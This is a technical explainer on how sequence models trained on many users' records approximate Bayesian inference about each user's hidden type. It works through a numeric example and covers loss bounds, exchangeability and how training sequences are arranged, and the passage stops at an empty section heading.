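# Sequence models trained on many users as Bayesian inference about the individual user

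## Background: inferring what kind of user one is dealing with

A sequence model reads a series of items and gives a probability for each possible next item. Large language models, which predict the next piece of a text, are the best-known kind. Developers often train sequence models on records of what many different people chose, answered or wrote. Such records pose a problem that a single person's record would not, because people act differently in the same situation and the records aren't labelled with the sort of person who produced them. The standard statistical method is to start with how common each sort of person is, use Bayes' rule to update those probabilities based on what the person in question has done so far, and predict from the result. Since at least 2018, researchers have argued that trained sequence models come to do roughly the same thing without anyone programming the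 rule into them.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who ask an assistant how best to treat lower back pain: a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail and clinical protocols, and someone with no medical background who wants simple advice in plain language. An answer that suits one hinders the other, and neither says which kind of user they are. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) presents a more controlled version of the problem, in which an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and learns after each round which flight the simulated user preferred. The assistant never observes how much the user cares about price, duration, stops or departure time, though those preferences determine all of the user's choices.

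### One example in numbers

The *user type*, written $\theta$, is the set of unobserved features that shape a person's behaviour, such as preferences, skill and opinions. It is assumed to stay fixed over the *history*, the sequence of that user's observed choices, answers or messages. Bose and colleagues point out that the same person may want rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology, so a fixed type has to include how preferences vary with the subject.

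Suppose an assistant offers a short and a long answer to every question, and the user picks one. There are two types of user. Type A makes up 80% of the population and chooses the long answer with probability 0.1, while type B makes up 20% and chooses it with probability 0.7. The 80/20 split is the *population prior* $P(\theta)$, the probability that a user is of each type before the assistant knows anything about them. The probabilities 0.1 and 0.7 determine the *likelihood* $P(x \mid \theta)$, the probability that a user of a given type behaves as observed. Given the user's type, each choice is independent of the others.

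For a stranger, the right probability to predict for the long answer is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.22$. But every user chooses the long answer either 10% or 70% of the time, so an assistant that kept predicting 22% for each person would be wrong about all of them.

Now the user chooses the long answer twice. The *posterior* is the probability of each user type after Bayes' rule has taken the history $x_{1:n}$ into account:

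$$P(\theta \mid x_{1:n}) = \frac{P(\theta)\,P(x_{1:n} \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,P(x_{1:n} \mid \theta')}$$

For type A the numerator is $0.8 \times 0.1^2 = 0.008$, and for type B it is $0.2 \times 0.7^2 = 0.098$. The two sum to 0.106, so the posterior for B is $0.098/0.106 = 0.925$. The *posterior predictive* is the prediction of the user's next behaviour, averaged over user types with the posterior as weights:

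$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\theta} P(x_{n+1} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid x_{1:n})$$

That gives $0.075 \times 0.1 + 0.925 \times 0.7 = 0.655$ for a third long choice. Other short histories work the same way:

| History | Posterior for type B | Predicted probability of a long choice next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.200 | 0.220 |
| short | 0.077 | 0.146 |
| long | 0.636 | 0.482 |
| long, short (either order) | 0.368 | 0.321 |
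| long, long | 0.925 | 0.655 |

Each long choice multiplies the odds of B against A by 7 (0.7 divided by 0.1), and each short choice divides them by 3. These steps give the same result in any order, so the order of the choices does not affect the posterior. It does not affect the probability of a history either, which makes histories in this population *exchangeable*.

Counting users also gives 0.655. Of 1,000 users, about 106 will choose the long answer twice in a row: 8 of the 800 in type A and 98 of the 200 in type B. About 69 of those 106 will choose it a third time, which is 65.5%. The prediction is therefore *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because a predictor that ignored all histories and predicted 0.22 every time would also be calibrated, since 22% of all choices in this population are long answers.

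*Log loss*, the usual training objective, does distinguish the two predictors. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome, so lower is better. On the third choice of those 106 users, predicting 0.655 gives an average log loss of 0.64 (with natural logarithms), and predicting 0.22 gives 1.08. The gap of 0.43 is the *KL divergence*, the average extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true.

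### Doubt about the user and doubt about the choice

Some of the uncertainty about the third choice is *epistemic*, meaning uncertainty about the user that more data would remove. The rest is *aleatoric*, meaning randomness in the user's behaviour that would remain even if we knew for certain that the user was of type B. Ye and Namkoong (2024) write in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* that the posterior measures epistemic uncertainty and the likelihood represents aleatoric uncertainty.

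The split is easy to calculate in the example. A two-way choice with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and the epistemic part is the variance that comes from not knowing which type's $p$ applies. Before any choice, the epistemic part is 0.058 of a total variance of 0.172. It rises to 0.083 of 0.250 after one long choice, then falls to 0.025 of 0.226 after two. The rise is correct because type A was fairly likely at first, and the first long choice brings the two types much closer to equally likely. A model that grew more confident with every observation would therefore be making a mistake.

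Researchers dispute these terms. Under a much-cited 2017 definition, epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that enough data can explain away. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects that this is true only of the right kind of data. Suppose some type B users wanted long answers everywhere and others wanted them everywhere except on medical questions. A thousand choices about cooking would not separate these users, but a handful about medicine probably would. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and proposes replacing both terms with measures based on the decision at hand and the losses it could incur. The original distinction seems harmless enough in a population with two known types, but the objection about the right kind of data matters more with real people.

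### From the formula to a network

With two types of user, the calculation is easy to do by hand. Qiu and colleagues simulate 624 types of flight customer, which a computer can still enumerate easily. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant must work out what a person is trying to achieve, and there are about $10^{400}$ possible goals, far too many to list or to reweight after every action.

*Amortized inference* is one way around the problem. Developers train one network on many cases, so that a single pass through it replaces a separate Bayesian calculation for each new case. The name is borrowed from accounting because the large amount of computation done in training is spread over many later uses. Each later use can be several orders of magnitude faster than the classical method of drawing samples from the posterior, according to *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024), a review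 of such methods.

A sequence model processes the user's history in a single pass. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, and only the activity inside the network changes as the history grows. Adapting to the input in this way is called *in-context learning*. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states that, in the ideal case where the network is expressive enough and training fully converges, the training objective makes this adaptation the best possible one.

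In the running example, a network that does this would output the probability that the next choice is long, which should be 0.655 after two long choices. It would not name a user type or print a posterior, because nobody labelled the training users A or B and its only job is to predict the next choice. An output near 0.22 would mean that the network had not adapted at all, and an output near 1.0 would mean that it was copying the user's record and ignoring the population. An output of 0.7 would mean that it was treating the user as certainly type B. That error is small after two long choices, but after only one, when B is 64% likely, it gives 0.7 where the correct answer is 0.482. The Bayesian assistant that Qiu and colleagues used as their standard avoids this error by keeping a probability for every possible set of preferences instead of committing to the most likely one. The off-the-shelf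 language models that they compared with it (Gemini 1.5 Pro and others, several generations old by now) often stopped improving after the first round.

The network should also give 0.321 for one long and one short choice, regardless of their order. But *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, notes that the predictions of actual language models change with the order of the examples in the input.

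### Predicting, holding and using a belief

People who describe a trained model as "inferring the user's type" may mean any of three things:

- The model **predicts as the posterior would**: its outputs match the posterior predictive.
- The model **holds something like the posterior inside**: its internal activations carry the 0.925, or something equivalent to it.
- The model **uses what it holds**: its output depends on that internal quantity and would change in the appropriate way if someone altered it.

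The running example makes it look easier than it is to get from a model's predictions to the beliefs it holds about the user. With only types A and B, the prediction always equals 0.1 plus 0.6 times the posterior for B, so anyone who sees 0.655 can work back to 0.925. If we add a type C whose members choose the long answer with probability 0.4, a prediction of 0.4 could come from certainty that the user is a C or from an even split between A and B. One more long choice would distinguish these beliefs, because the prediction would stay at 0.4 in the first case and rise to 0.625 in the second. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, make the general point that different posteriors can give the same prediction, and add that some give the same predictions along the whole sequence. They also stress that a real trained network only approximates the ideal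 predictor, which leaves open what prior and posterior it has learned.

The phrase "something like the posterior" is somewhat loose. In the example, the posterior depends only on the number of long and short choices, so a network could store those two counts and compute its prediction directly from them. Whether such a network holds a belief about the user depends partly on how "belief" is defined.

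A language model can hold beliefs about a user without using them in its recommendations. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined two versions of a model from the flight experiments, one trained to imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations and one trained on the users' true choices. Using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activations, they recovered beliefs about the user from both versions, though more accurately from the first. When they overwrote those beliefs, the first version's recommendations tended to follow the new ones, while the second version's responses stayed close to chance. Because an assistant with perfect beliefs can still use them incorrectly, Tsvilodub and colleagues also ask whether a model that uses its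 beliefs weighs how good each option would be under each possible set of preferences.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) likewise separates observations, beliefs and actions, and looks for failures in the links between them. It finds that language models can update their beliefs in an approximately Bayesian way, but become worse at this as an interaction goes on.

These distinctions matter in practice for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to. A standard formal model is the assistance game, in which a human and an assistant work towards the same reward but only the human observes the parameters that define it. As *AssistanceZero* notes, the assistant's policy cannot depend on parameters that the assistant cannot observe. The assistant can at best act well on a justified belief about them, so even a flawless assistant will sometimes be wrong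 about a person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes that belief as a posterior over goals, which the assistant updates after each human action. What an action reveals depends on the human's whole policy, including what that person would have done with a different goal. An overseer checking such an assistant would like to inspect the belief directly, but this is little help in predicting the assistant's actions if they don't depend on that belief.

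### Where the idea came from

The statistical half of the idea comes from hierarchical Bayesian models, which describe individuals and the population they belong to at the same time. Marketing researchers adopted them because they faced the stranger problem. In 2003, Rossi and Allenby observed in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing* that purchase records covered many households but, in most product categories, rarely held more than 20 observations for each. A hierarchical model pools information across households. It has a likelihood $p(y_i \mid \theta_i)$ for the purchases of household $i$, a first-stage prior $p(\theta_i \mid \tau)$ for how households vary, and a second-stage prior $p(\tau \mid h)$ for the unknown shape of that variation. The model has to learn $\tau$ from everyone's data, whereas the assistant in the running example is given it in advance as the 80/20 split.

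Pooling pulls estimates for an individual towards the population, an effect called *shrinkage*. If an individual makes two long choices out of two, the estimated rate from those choices alone is 1.0, but pooling lowers the prediction to 0.655. Rossi and Allenby credit Efron and Morris, among others, with the empirical Bayes approach of the 1970s, which estimates the prior, and therefore the strength of the pull, from the data.

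They also record the objection that real customers hardly fall into a few uniform segments, and that a model with only a handful of types cannot represent anyone more extreme than its most extreme type. In the running example, the model would never give a prediction above 0.7 for a user who *always* wanted the long answer, however long the history. This is a case of *misspecification*, in which none of the model's user types matches the real user.

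Even a little data about an individual can be valuable. In *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing*, Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby (1996) estimated that tailoring coupons to each household using a single observed purchase would raise net coupon revenue by 50% over sending everyone the same coupon. With fairly short purchase histories, the gain would be 2.5 times that of the uniform approach.

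The other half comes from meta-learning, a branch of machine learning in which researchers have, since the early 1990s, trained systems on many tasks so that they learn new ones quickly. In *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) connected the two traditions by showing that one popular meta-learning method amounts to inference in a hierarchical Bayesian model. That method still adjusts the model's weights for each new task.

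In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) applied meta-learning to individuals instead of tasks. They trained a network on the behaviour of simulated agents in small grid worlds, and it learned to predict what an unfamiliar agent would do next without a hand-built model of how agents plan. They treated the information about agents in general stored in the network's weights as the prior, and the network's summary of a particular agent as the posterior. For the simplest agents, its predictions were close to those of exact Bayesian inference.

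A year later, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave the general account in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. Networks with a memory, trained across many tasks, behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model. This happens because each training example is already a draw from the posterior predictive distribution, so learning to predict these examples replaces computing the Bayesian updates. Aswadi and colleagues apply the same account to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and call a transformer trained on such data a Bayes-filtered transformer.

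## What the training objective guarantees

The general account by Ortega and colleagues rests on a short derivation showing that, of all the ways to predict a user's next choice from the history, the posterior predictive has the lowest expected log loss on histories from many users. The derivation needs only Bayes' rule and one fact about the KL divergence.

### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

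Each training history comes about in two steps. First a user of some type turns up, with a frequency given by the population prior, and then that user makes choices according to the likelihood. Nobody records the type, so the probability of a history is an average over types:

$$P(x_{1:n}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}, \theta)$$

In the running example this gives 0.106 for two long choices in a row, and $0.8 \times 0.1^3 + 0.2 \times 0.7^3 = 0.0694$ for three. The probability of a third long choice after two is therefore $0.0694/0.106 = 0.655$, the same number that Bayes' rule gave. The two always agree:

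$$P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}) = \frac{P(x_{1:t})}{P(x_{1:t-1})} = \sum_\theta P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid x_{1:t-1})$$

The second equality holds because dividing each type's share of the history's probability by the total is exactly what Bayes' rule does.

Now let $q$ stand for the predictions of some sequence model. At each position its log loss, $-\log q$, equals $-\log P + \log(P/q)$. Averaging over all users and adding up the positions splits the expected loss in two:

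$$L(q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[H(P(\cdot \mid x_{1:t-1}))\big] + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{1:t-1}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x_{1:t-1})\big)\big]$$

The first sum is an *entropy*, the average log loss that remains even when the predictions are the true probabilities. It doesn't contain $q$, so training cannot change it. The second sum is never negative, and it is zero only if $q$ matches $P$ at every position, after every history that can occur. The loss is therefore lowest when $q$ is the posterior predictive. Jeon, Lee and colleagues prove this as a lemma in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (2024), showing that any predictor's loss is the Bayesian predictor's loss plus a KL divergence at each position.

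Of every 1,000 users, 106 start with two long choices, and 65.5% of those make a third. If a network gives probability $q$ to a third long choice, its average loss on these users is $-0.655 \log q - 0.345 \log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.655$. Training minimizes this kind of loss for every history at once.

Log loss isn't essential. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, train with squared error, for which the best prediction is the posterior mean. For a two-way choice coded as 0 or 1, that mean is again 0.655.

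Training doesn't use type labels, because the loss compares predictions only with choices. The data are already weighted by the posterior, so Ortega and colleagues call them "Bayes-filtered", which is the source of the term Aswadi and colleagues use for transformers. A network needs labels if it is trained to output the posterior itself. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained such a network in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* and needed simulated datasets that each included the true value of the hidden variable.

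Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They supposed that every training document has a hidden "concept" that shapes the whole document, much as a user type shapes a history. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. They then *assumed* that the model fits the training distribution exactly, and asked what it would predict from a prompt that looks unlike any such document, such as a bare list of names and nationalities. Its prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by their posterior probability given the prompt. As examples accumulate, the weight on each wrong concept shrinks exponentially, provided that the concepts are different enough for the evidence from the examples to outweigh the prompt's mismatch with the training documents.

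The running example has no odd prompts, so only the difference between the types matters. When the user is a B, each choice divides the odds of A against B by about 2.8 (as a geometric average). When the user is an A, each choice divides the odds of B against A by about 2.2. Ten choices are usually enough to identify the user's type.

The training objective doesn't require a separate step in which the model recognizes the type of user before predicting, and a network that committed to one type first would usually have a higher loss. Panwar and colleagues argue against such a two-step account for mixtures of tasks, since computing the weighted average already covers both recognizing the task and predicting.

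### User types as a summary of unseen answers

The derivation assumed that user types exist. This assumption is awkward for real people, because nobody has ever observed a user type. Ye and Namkoong give the example of a system that asks a patient questions to judge the patient's mental health. The "mental state" it is supposed to infer is neither well defined nor recorded anywhere.

A theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in the 1930s makes the assumption easier to accept. Suppose that a sequence of choices is exchangeable and could go on forever. Then there must be some quantity $\theta$, with a prior $\pi$, such that the choices are independent once $\theta$ is given:

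$$P(x_{1:n}) = \int \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid \theta)\, \pi(d\theta) \quad \text{for every } n$$

The running example started with types and derived exchangeability from them. De Finetti's theorem works in the opposite direction, deriving the types and their prior from exchangeability, which is a claim about observable choices.

Without the condition that the sequence could go on forever, exchangeable choices need not come from a mixture of types choosing independently. Suppose each person takes exactly one long and one short answer, with both orders equally likely. The pair is exchangeable, but no such mixture could produce it, because anyone who sometimes picks long would sometimes pick it twice, and anyone who never does would pick short twice.

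In the running example $\theta$ turns out to be something quite ordinary, namely the share of long answers that the user would choose in the long run, 10% or 70%. Anyone who had the user's complete, endless record could read the type off it. Ye and Namkoong draw the conclusion that uncertainty about the user is the same thing as uncertainty about answers not yet seen. After two long choices, saying that the user is a B with probability 0.925 amounts to saying that, with probability 0.925, the share of long answers in the rest of the record will settle at 70%. For the patient, the question about a mental state becomes a question about how the patient would answer everything on the survey that nobody has asked yet. (A model's own simulated answers can stand in for the missing ones, which gives one way of reading a posterior out of it.)

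This formulation can be tested by hiding some of the recorded answers and measuring how well the model predicts them, whereas nobody can directly check a claim about a hidden mental state. It also requires each prediction to equal the average of the possible next predictions, weighted by their probabilities. A predictor whose revisions do not average out to zero in this way is not Bayesian under any prior. For example, after one long choice, the predicted probability of another is 0.482. The next choice will raise the prediction to 0.655 if it is long and lower it to 0.321 if it is short, and the weighted average of those two values is 0.482.

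Ye and Namkoong also describe training as a form of empirical Bayes. Training adjusts the network's predictions to make the recorded histories as probable as possible, and empirical Bayes chooses a prior by the same criterion. In the running example, the 80/20 split can be inferred from the records, where 22% of users begin with a long choice, 10.6% with two and 6.94% with three. If there are just two types, these three figures are enough to solve for the share of B users and each type's rate of choosing long.

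De Finetti's theorem covers only exchangeable data, and not everything people do is exchangeable. Ye and Namkoong say that in question answering, it is reasonable to treat whole question-and-answer pairs as exchangeable, but not the words inside them. People also learn, get bored and react to what they have just read. Aswadi and colleagues use a related theorem, by Diaconis and Freedman, for sequences in which each item depends on the one before. It assumes that the sequence has a weaker symmetry than exchangeability and that every state keeps recurring. The hidden quantity is then a table of transition probabilities, such as the probability that the user picks a short answer right after a long one.

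The optimality result holds whether or not the sequence is exchangeable. For any process, the loss splits into entropy and KL divergence, and it is lowest when the model predicts the true probability of the next item given the history. Exchangeability only helps to justify describing that probability as an inference about a fixed user.

### How much correct inference lowers the loss

We can calculate how much a predictor loses by having to infer the type instead of being told it. The table gives the expected log loss in bits for the running example.

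| | Predictor told the type | Bayesian predictor | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st choice | 0.551 | 0.760 | 0.209 |
| 2nd choice | 0.551 | 0.688 | 0.136 |
| 3rd choice | 0.551 | 0.650 | 0.099 |
| first 10 choices, total | 5.51 | 6.20 | 0.68 |
| first 100 choices, total | 55.15 | 55.87 | 0.72 |

The excess stops growing at 0.72 bits, however long the history. Jeon and colleagues prove that the total excess equals the *mutual information* between the history and the type, which is the amount that the history reveals about the type:

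$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(x_{1:n} \mid \theta)}{P(x_{1:n})}\right] = I(x_{1:n}; \theta) \le H(\theta)$$

A history cannot reveal more information about the type than the type's entropy, $H(\theta)$. For an 80/20 split between two types, the entropy is $-0.8 \log_2 0.8 - 0.2 \log_2 0.2 = 0.72$ bits. This result is much older than language models, and *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) describes a version of it as well known.

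The excess differs between types, which the average doesn't show. The probability of a history is a sum over types, so it can't be smaller than any one type's contribution, $P(\theta)\,P(x_{1:n} \mid \theta)$. Taking logarithms shows that the excess for a user of type $\theta$ is at most $-\log P(\theta)$ on every history, not just on average. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) gives this bound for any list of possible processes with positive weights. The bound is 0.32 bits for type A and 2.32 bits for type B. So even a perfect Bayesian predictor makes worse predictions for the rarer users at first, and most of the excess from not knowing the type falls on them.

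Training puts strong pressure on a network to adapt to the user in some way, because one that ignored histories and always predicted 0.22 would incur an extra 0.21 bits of loss on every choice, or about 21 bits over a hundred. The pressure to adapt correctly is much weaker. A network that updates properly but starts from a 50/50 prior predicts 0.40 for a stranger, where the right answer is 0.22, and 0.625 after one long choice, where the right answer is 0.482. These errors are large, but the extra loss from the wrong prior can't exceed the KL divergence between the two priors, which is 0.28 bits for the entire history. Over a hundred choices, that is about half a percent of the total loss.

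With text, the proportion could be far smaller. Suppose each choice came inside a message whose wording added another 100 bits to even the best predictor's loss, for reasons unrelated to the type of user. Over a hundred messages, the same 0.28 bits would then be around 0.003% of the loss. A developer who looked only at average loss would probably never notice it. Looking at the loss at each position would help, since most of the 0.28 bits comes from the first few choices.

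The fixed ceiling requires a limited number of types. If people's rates of choosing long varied continuously, the entropy of the type would be infinite and the bound would no longer limit the excess. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* shows that, for some large families of processes, no prior can keep the excess below a constant. The excess often grows slowly, though. Ye and Namkoong show that for types described by $d$ numbers, the leading term in the total excess is $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$. Each doubling of the history therefore adds about half a bit for each of the $d$ numbers, and the excess *per choice* still shrinks towards zero.

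### What the result leaves open

The results so far concern the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve. Actual training uses a finite sample of users and a network of limited size, and the optimization may stop well short of the minimum. Jeon and Van Roy deliberately set computational limits aside, following Claude Shannon's approach of first asking what the available information makes possible. Their theory describes how well an ideal learner could do rather than how well a given network does.

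Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, try to put a number on the shortfall. Under squared error, the model's risk is the sum of two parts. One is the *posterior variance*, the uncertainty that even the Bayesian predictor has about the case in front of it, and no amount of training removes it. The other is the *Bayes gap*, the average squared distance between the trained model's predictions and the Bayesian ones. For $N$ training sequences of length $p$ and a network with $m$ learned features, their upper bound on the gap is, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

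$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N}$$

where $d$ is the effective dimension of the data and $\alpha$ measures how smooth the function to be learned is. More features make the first term smaller and the second larger. Longer histories help only with the second. The last term shrinks only when there are more sequences, which here means more users, so in this bound a few very long records can't replace many people. (With few users there is the further danger that the network memorizes them and treats them as the whole population.) The theorem covers a simplified transformer that gives equal weight to every item in the history, and it assumes that training finds the best weights for the sample. It's evidence about how the gap scales, and probably not a number anyone should plug their own training run into.

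The guarantee also doesn't cover histories that never occur in training. The loss weights each KL term by the probability of its history, so if that probability is zero, the predictions after that history don't affect the loss. Ortega and colleagues list unfamiliar inputs and histories longer than those in training among the cases where the theory gives no guarantee.

The length of a user's history can matter even when nothing about the user is unusual. Suppose the training histories in the running example were only two choices long, and consider a different population in which 54% of people never choose long and 46% choose it 48% of the time. In that population the right prediction is 0.22 for a stranger, 0.482 after a long choice and 0.146 after a short one. These match the original population, so no number of two-choice histories could distinguish the two. But after two long choices, the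 right prediction for a third is 0.482 in the new population and 0.655 in the old one. A network with a perfect training loss could give either value, or a different one.

The guarantee applies only to the original training objective, and developers of assistants often train further with a different one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) analyses a common kind of reinforcement learning that rewards a model's outputs but penalizes departures from its earlier behaviour. The optimum is the earlier distribution multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the earlier model gave a long choice a probability of 0.655, and short choices received one unit more reward with $\beta = 1$, the new optimum would give the long choice a probability of 0.411. This is no longer a forecast of what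 the user will do, though it may be a sensible output for an assistant.

### Users who behave alike but differ in their interests

The loss depends on user types only through the probabilities of histories, so it cannot distinguish two types that give the same probability to every history. This limitation comes from the derivation itself. More data, a bigger network and better optimization would not remove it, though they would all narrow the gaps described above.

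Suppose type B consists of two groups who choose long answers equally often. One group, 12% of the population, reads the long answers and benefits from them. The other, 8%, picks them because length is reassuring, but would be better off with short ones. With medical questions, the first group might be people managing a chronic illness, and the second people whose health anxiety gets worse the more they read. Every choice multiplies the probability of both groups by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at 3 to 2. After two long choices, the posterior is 0.555 for the first group and 0.370 for the second. After a thousand choices, the model can assign nearly all the probability to type B, but the odds between the two groups will still be 3 to 2.

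Splitting type B raises the entropy of the type from 0.72 to 0.92 bits, but a history can still reveal at most 0.72 bits about the type. Xie and colleagues require concepts to be distinguishable for a related reason, since the posterior can't settle on one concept if another explains the examples equally well. Ortega and colleagues likewise note that the posterior over types need not converge. This doesn't harm prediction, because types that can't be told apart by their behaviour call for the same forecast. It does matter for an assistant that has to choose what is *good* for the user, because the two groups call for different answers.

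A network trained on choices alone cannot learn the 3 to 2 ratio, so it cannot use that ratio to act cautiously. Its loss is the same whether the true figures are 12% and 8%, 1% and 19%, or 20% and 0%. A statistician who wrote the model down by hand could put in 12% and 8% from outside evidence, such as a clinical study. Neither the individual's history nor the whole population's is enough to settle the question.

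Two people with different interests will usually differ in some observable way. The anxious readers might sleep badly, say so in a later message, or stop using the service. This suggests recording something besides people's choices as a remedy. If the histories included how people felt a week later, the two groups would no longer give the same probability to every history, and the derivation would apply to the difference between them. Even then, log loss weights a distinction by how much it improves prediction, so a follow-up answer that separates the groups only slightly might reduce the loss by a hundredth of a bit, however much the distinction matters to the person concerned.

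## Choosing the training sequences and the form of the model

The optimality result assumes that every training history comes from a single user, so developers have to arrange their records that way. They also have to decide whether to leave the belief about the user implicit in a sequence model or represent it as an explicit probability distribution.

### Arranging the records

Each sequence should contain only one user's behaviour. Suppose the developer in the running example pooled all users' choices, shuffled them and cut them into sequences of ten. Neighbouring choices would mostly come from different people, so a long choice would carry almost no information about the next one. The best prediction after any history would be about 0.22, so the network would not learn to adapt its prediction to the history.

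Ye and Namkoong define an item as a unit whose order in the sequence doesn't matter, such as a question with its answer, or a whole image rather than a pixel. In *Differentiable User Models* (Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski, 2022), which models simulated computer users, an item is a situation paired with the action the user took in it. The running example needs the same pairing if preferences vary by subject, because a model can't learn from choices alone that someone wants long answers about medicine and short ones about cooking.

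The model should read the questions, but the loss should cover only the user's answers. With $x$ for questions and $y$ for answers, Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, minimize

$$-\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \log q(y_{i+1} \mid x_{1:i},\, y_{1:i},\, x_{i+1})$$

Otherwise the wording of the questions would swamp small but important errors, such as those from a wrong population prior.

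Every prefix of a sequence is a separate training case, so a history of ten choices trains the model to predict from zero to nine earlier choices. Active users therefore add more terms to the loss than occasional ones, which can distort the learned prior. The sequences also need to be long enough. On a synthetic task, Ye and Namkoong measured the KL divergence between the exact posterior and the one recovered from their model. With one hidden number to infer, the divergence fell from 10.7 after training on sequences of two items to 0.083 at eight items. With eight hidden numbers, it was still 6.2 at eight items and fell to 0.19 only at 128. Short histories are probably not enough if users differ in many respects, though they may be if users differ in only one.

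For testing, developers should set aside whole users rather than a few answers from each. A network can memorize individuals, especially from text that contains names or habits of phrasing, and this would raise its score in a test on the same people. Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) infer people's values from survey answers in *VISTA*. They divided 5,652 World Values Survey respondents into 3,956 for training and 848 each for validation and testing. Their second survey, PrimeX, had only 858 respondents, so they split these into five groups and tested on each in turn.

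The data can also be split in other ways. Bose and colleagues held out a fifth of the *problems* that users asked about, which tests whether a method copes with new tasks. Agrawal and Domke (2021), in *Amortized Variational Inference in Simple Hierarchical Models*, hid a tenth of each person's film ratings. This suited their purpose of comparing ways to fit known users, but it can't show how well a model would do with new users.

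### Making order irrelevant

In the running example, the correct predictions don't depend on the order of the choices, so a perfectly trained network would ignore it. Real training is imperfect, and two features of an ordinary transformer let order affect its output. A transformer builds its representation of each item by taking weighted averages over other items, a step called attention, and an average doesn't depend on order. But most transformers add *positional embeddings*, numbers that mark each item's place in the sequence, so a long choice in first place is a different input from a long choice in fifth place. Most also use a *causal mask*, which stops each item from attending to later ones, so the second item's representation can draw on the first item but not the other way round. After a few layers, "long, short" can give a different result from "short, long" even without positional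 embeddings.

Ye and Namkoong compared three remedies on the same synthetic task:

- **Augmentation** shuffles each training sequence, so that the network sees the same history in many orders. A history of ten choices with three long ones has 120 of them.
- **A penalty** adds a term to the loss that punishes any difference between the prediction for the next item and the prediction for the item after it, given the same history. In the running example, both should be 0.482 after one long choice.
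- **A changed architecture** drops the positional embeddings and merges each question and answer into one input. The question that the model has to answer next comes with a zero in place of its answer, and a special mask controls which items it can attend to.

The changed architecture did best by a wide margin. With 0.2 million parameters, it came closer to the exact predictions than 9-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, an older language model. It also kept working on sequences much longer than the eight items it had trained on. Removing the positional embeddings from GPT-2 also gave a strong baseline, which suggests that they caused much of GPT-2's difficulty.

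Mittal and colleagues, including Namkoong, later found a gap in the argument for such masks. A mask can make each prediction independent of the order of the history before it, but exchangeability also requires the probability of the whole sequence to be independent of order. A history of one choice has only one possible order, so the mask places no constraint on the prediction that follows it. Suppose a network gives a stranger a 0.22 probability of making a long choice. After one long choice it correctly gives 0.482, but after one short choice it gives 0.3, where the right answer is 0.146. It then assigns "long, short" a probability of 0.114 and "short, long" a probability of 0.234, though the two should be equal.

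On synthetic curves, they also compared the standard causal mask with one that lets all past items attend to one another. The two did about equally well within the training length. Beyond it, the causal mask was about 10% better, and it was up to 20% more efficient in training. It also needed much less computation to run. If all items attend to one another, each new item changes the representation of every earlier one, so the computation to generate $T$ items grows as $T^3$. A causal model can store and reuse its earlier computations, which reduces this to $T^2$.

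The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Mittal and colleagues count the earlier architecture among the order-invariant ones, but Ye and Namkoong describe each item in it as attending only to itself and to earlier items, which resembles the causal mask that performed better in the later comparison. The benefit may therefore have come from dropping the positional embeddings and merging questions with answers. Both changes are easy to make when training a model from scratch, but a pretrained language model needs its positional embeddings to track word order within each message. For developers who start from a pretrained model, the obvious option is to shuffle whole question-and-answer pairs and then test whether order still affects the predictions.

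Shuffling is a mistake when order carries information. People learn and change their minds, and a model trained on shuffled histories can't distinguish last year's preferences from today's. Order can matter even in surveys, since Xu and colleagues note that respondents answer less carefully as a questionnaire goes on.

### Giving the belief an explicit form

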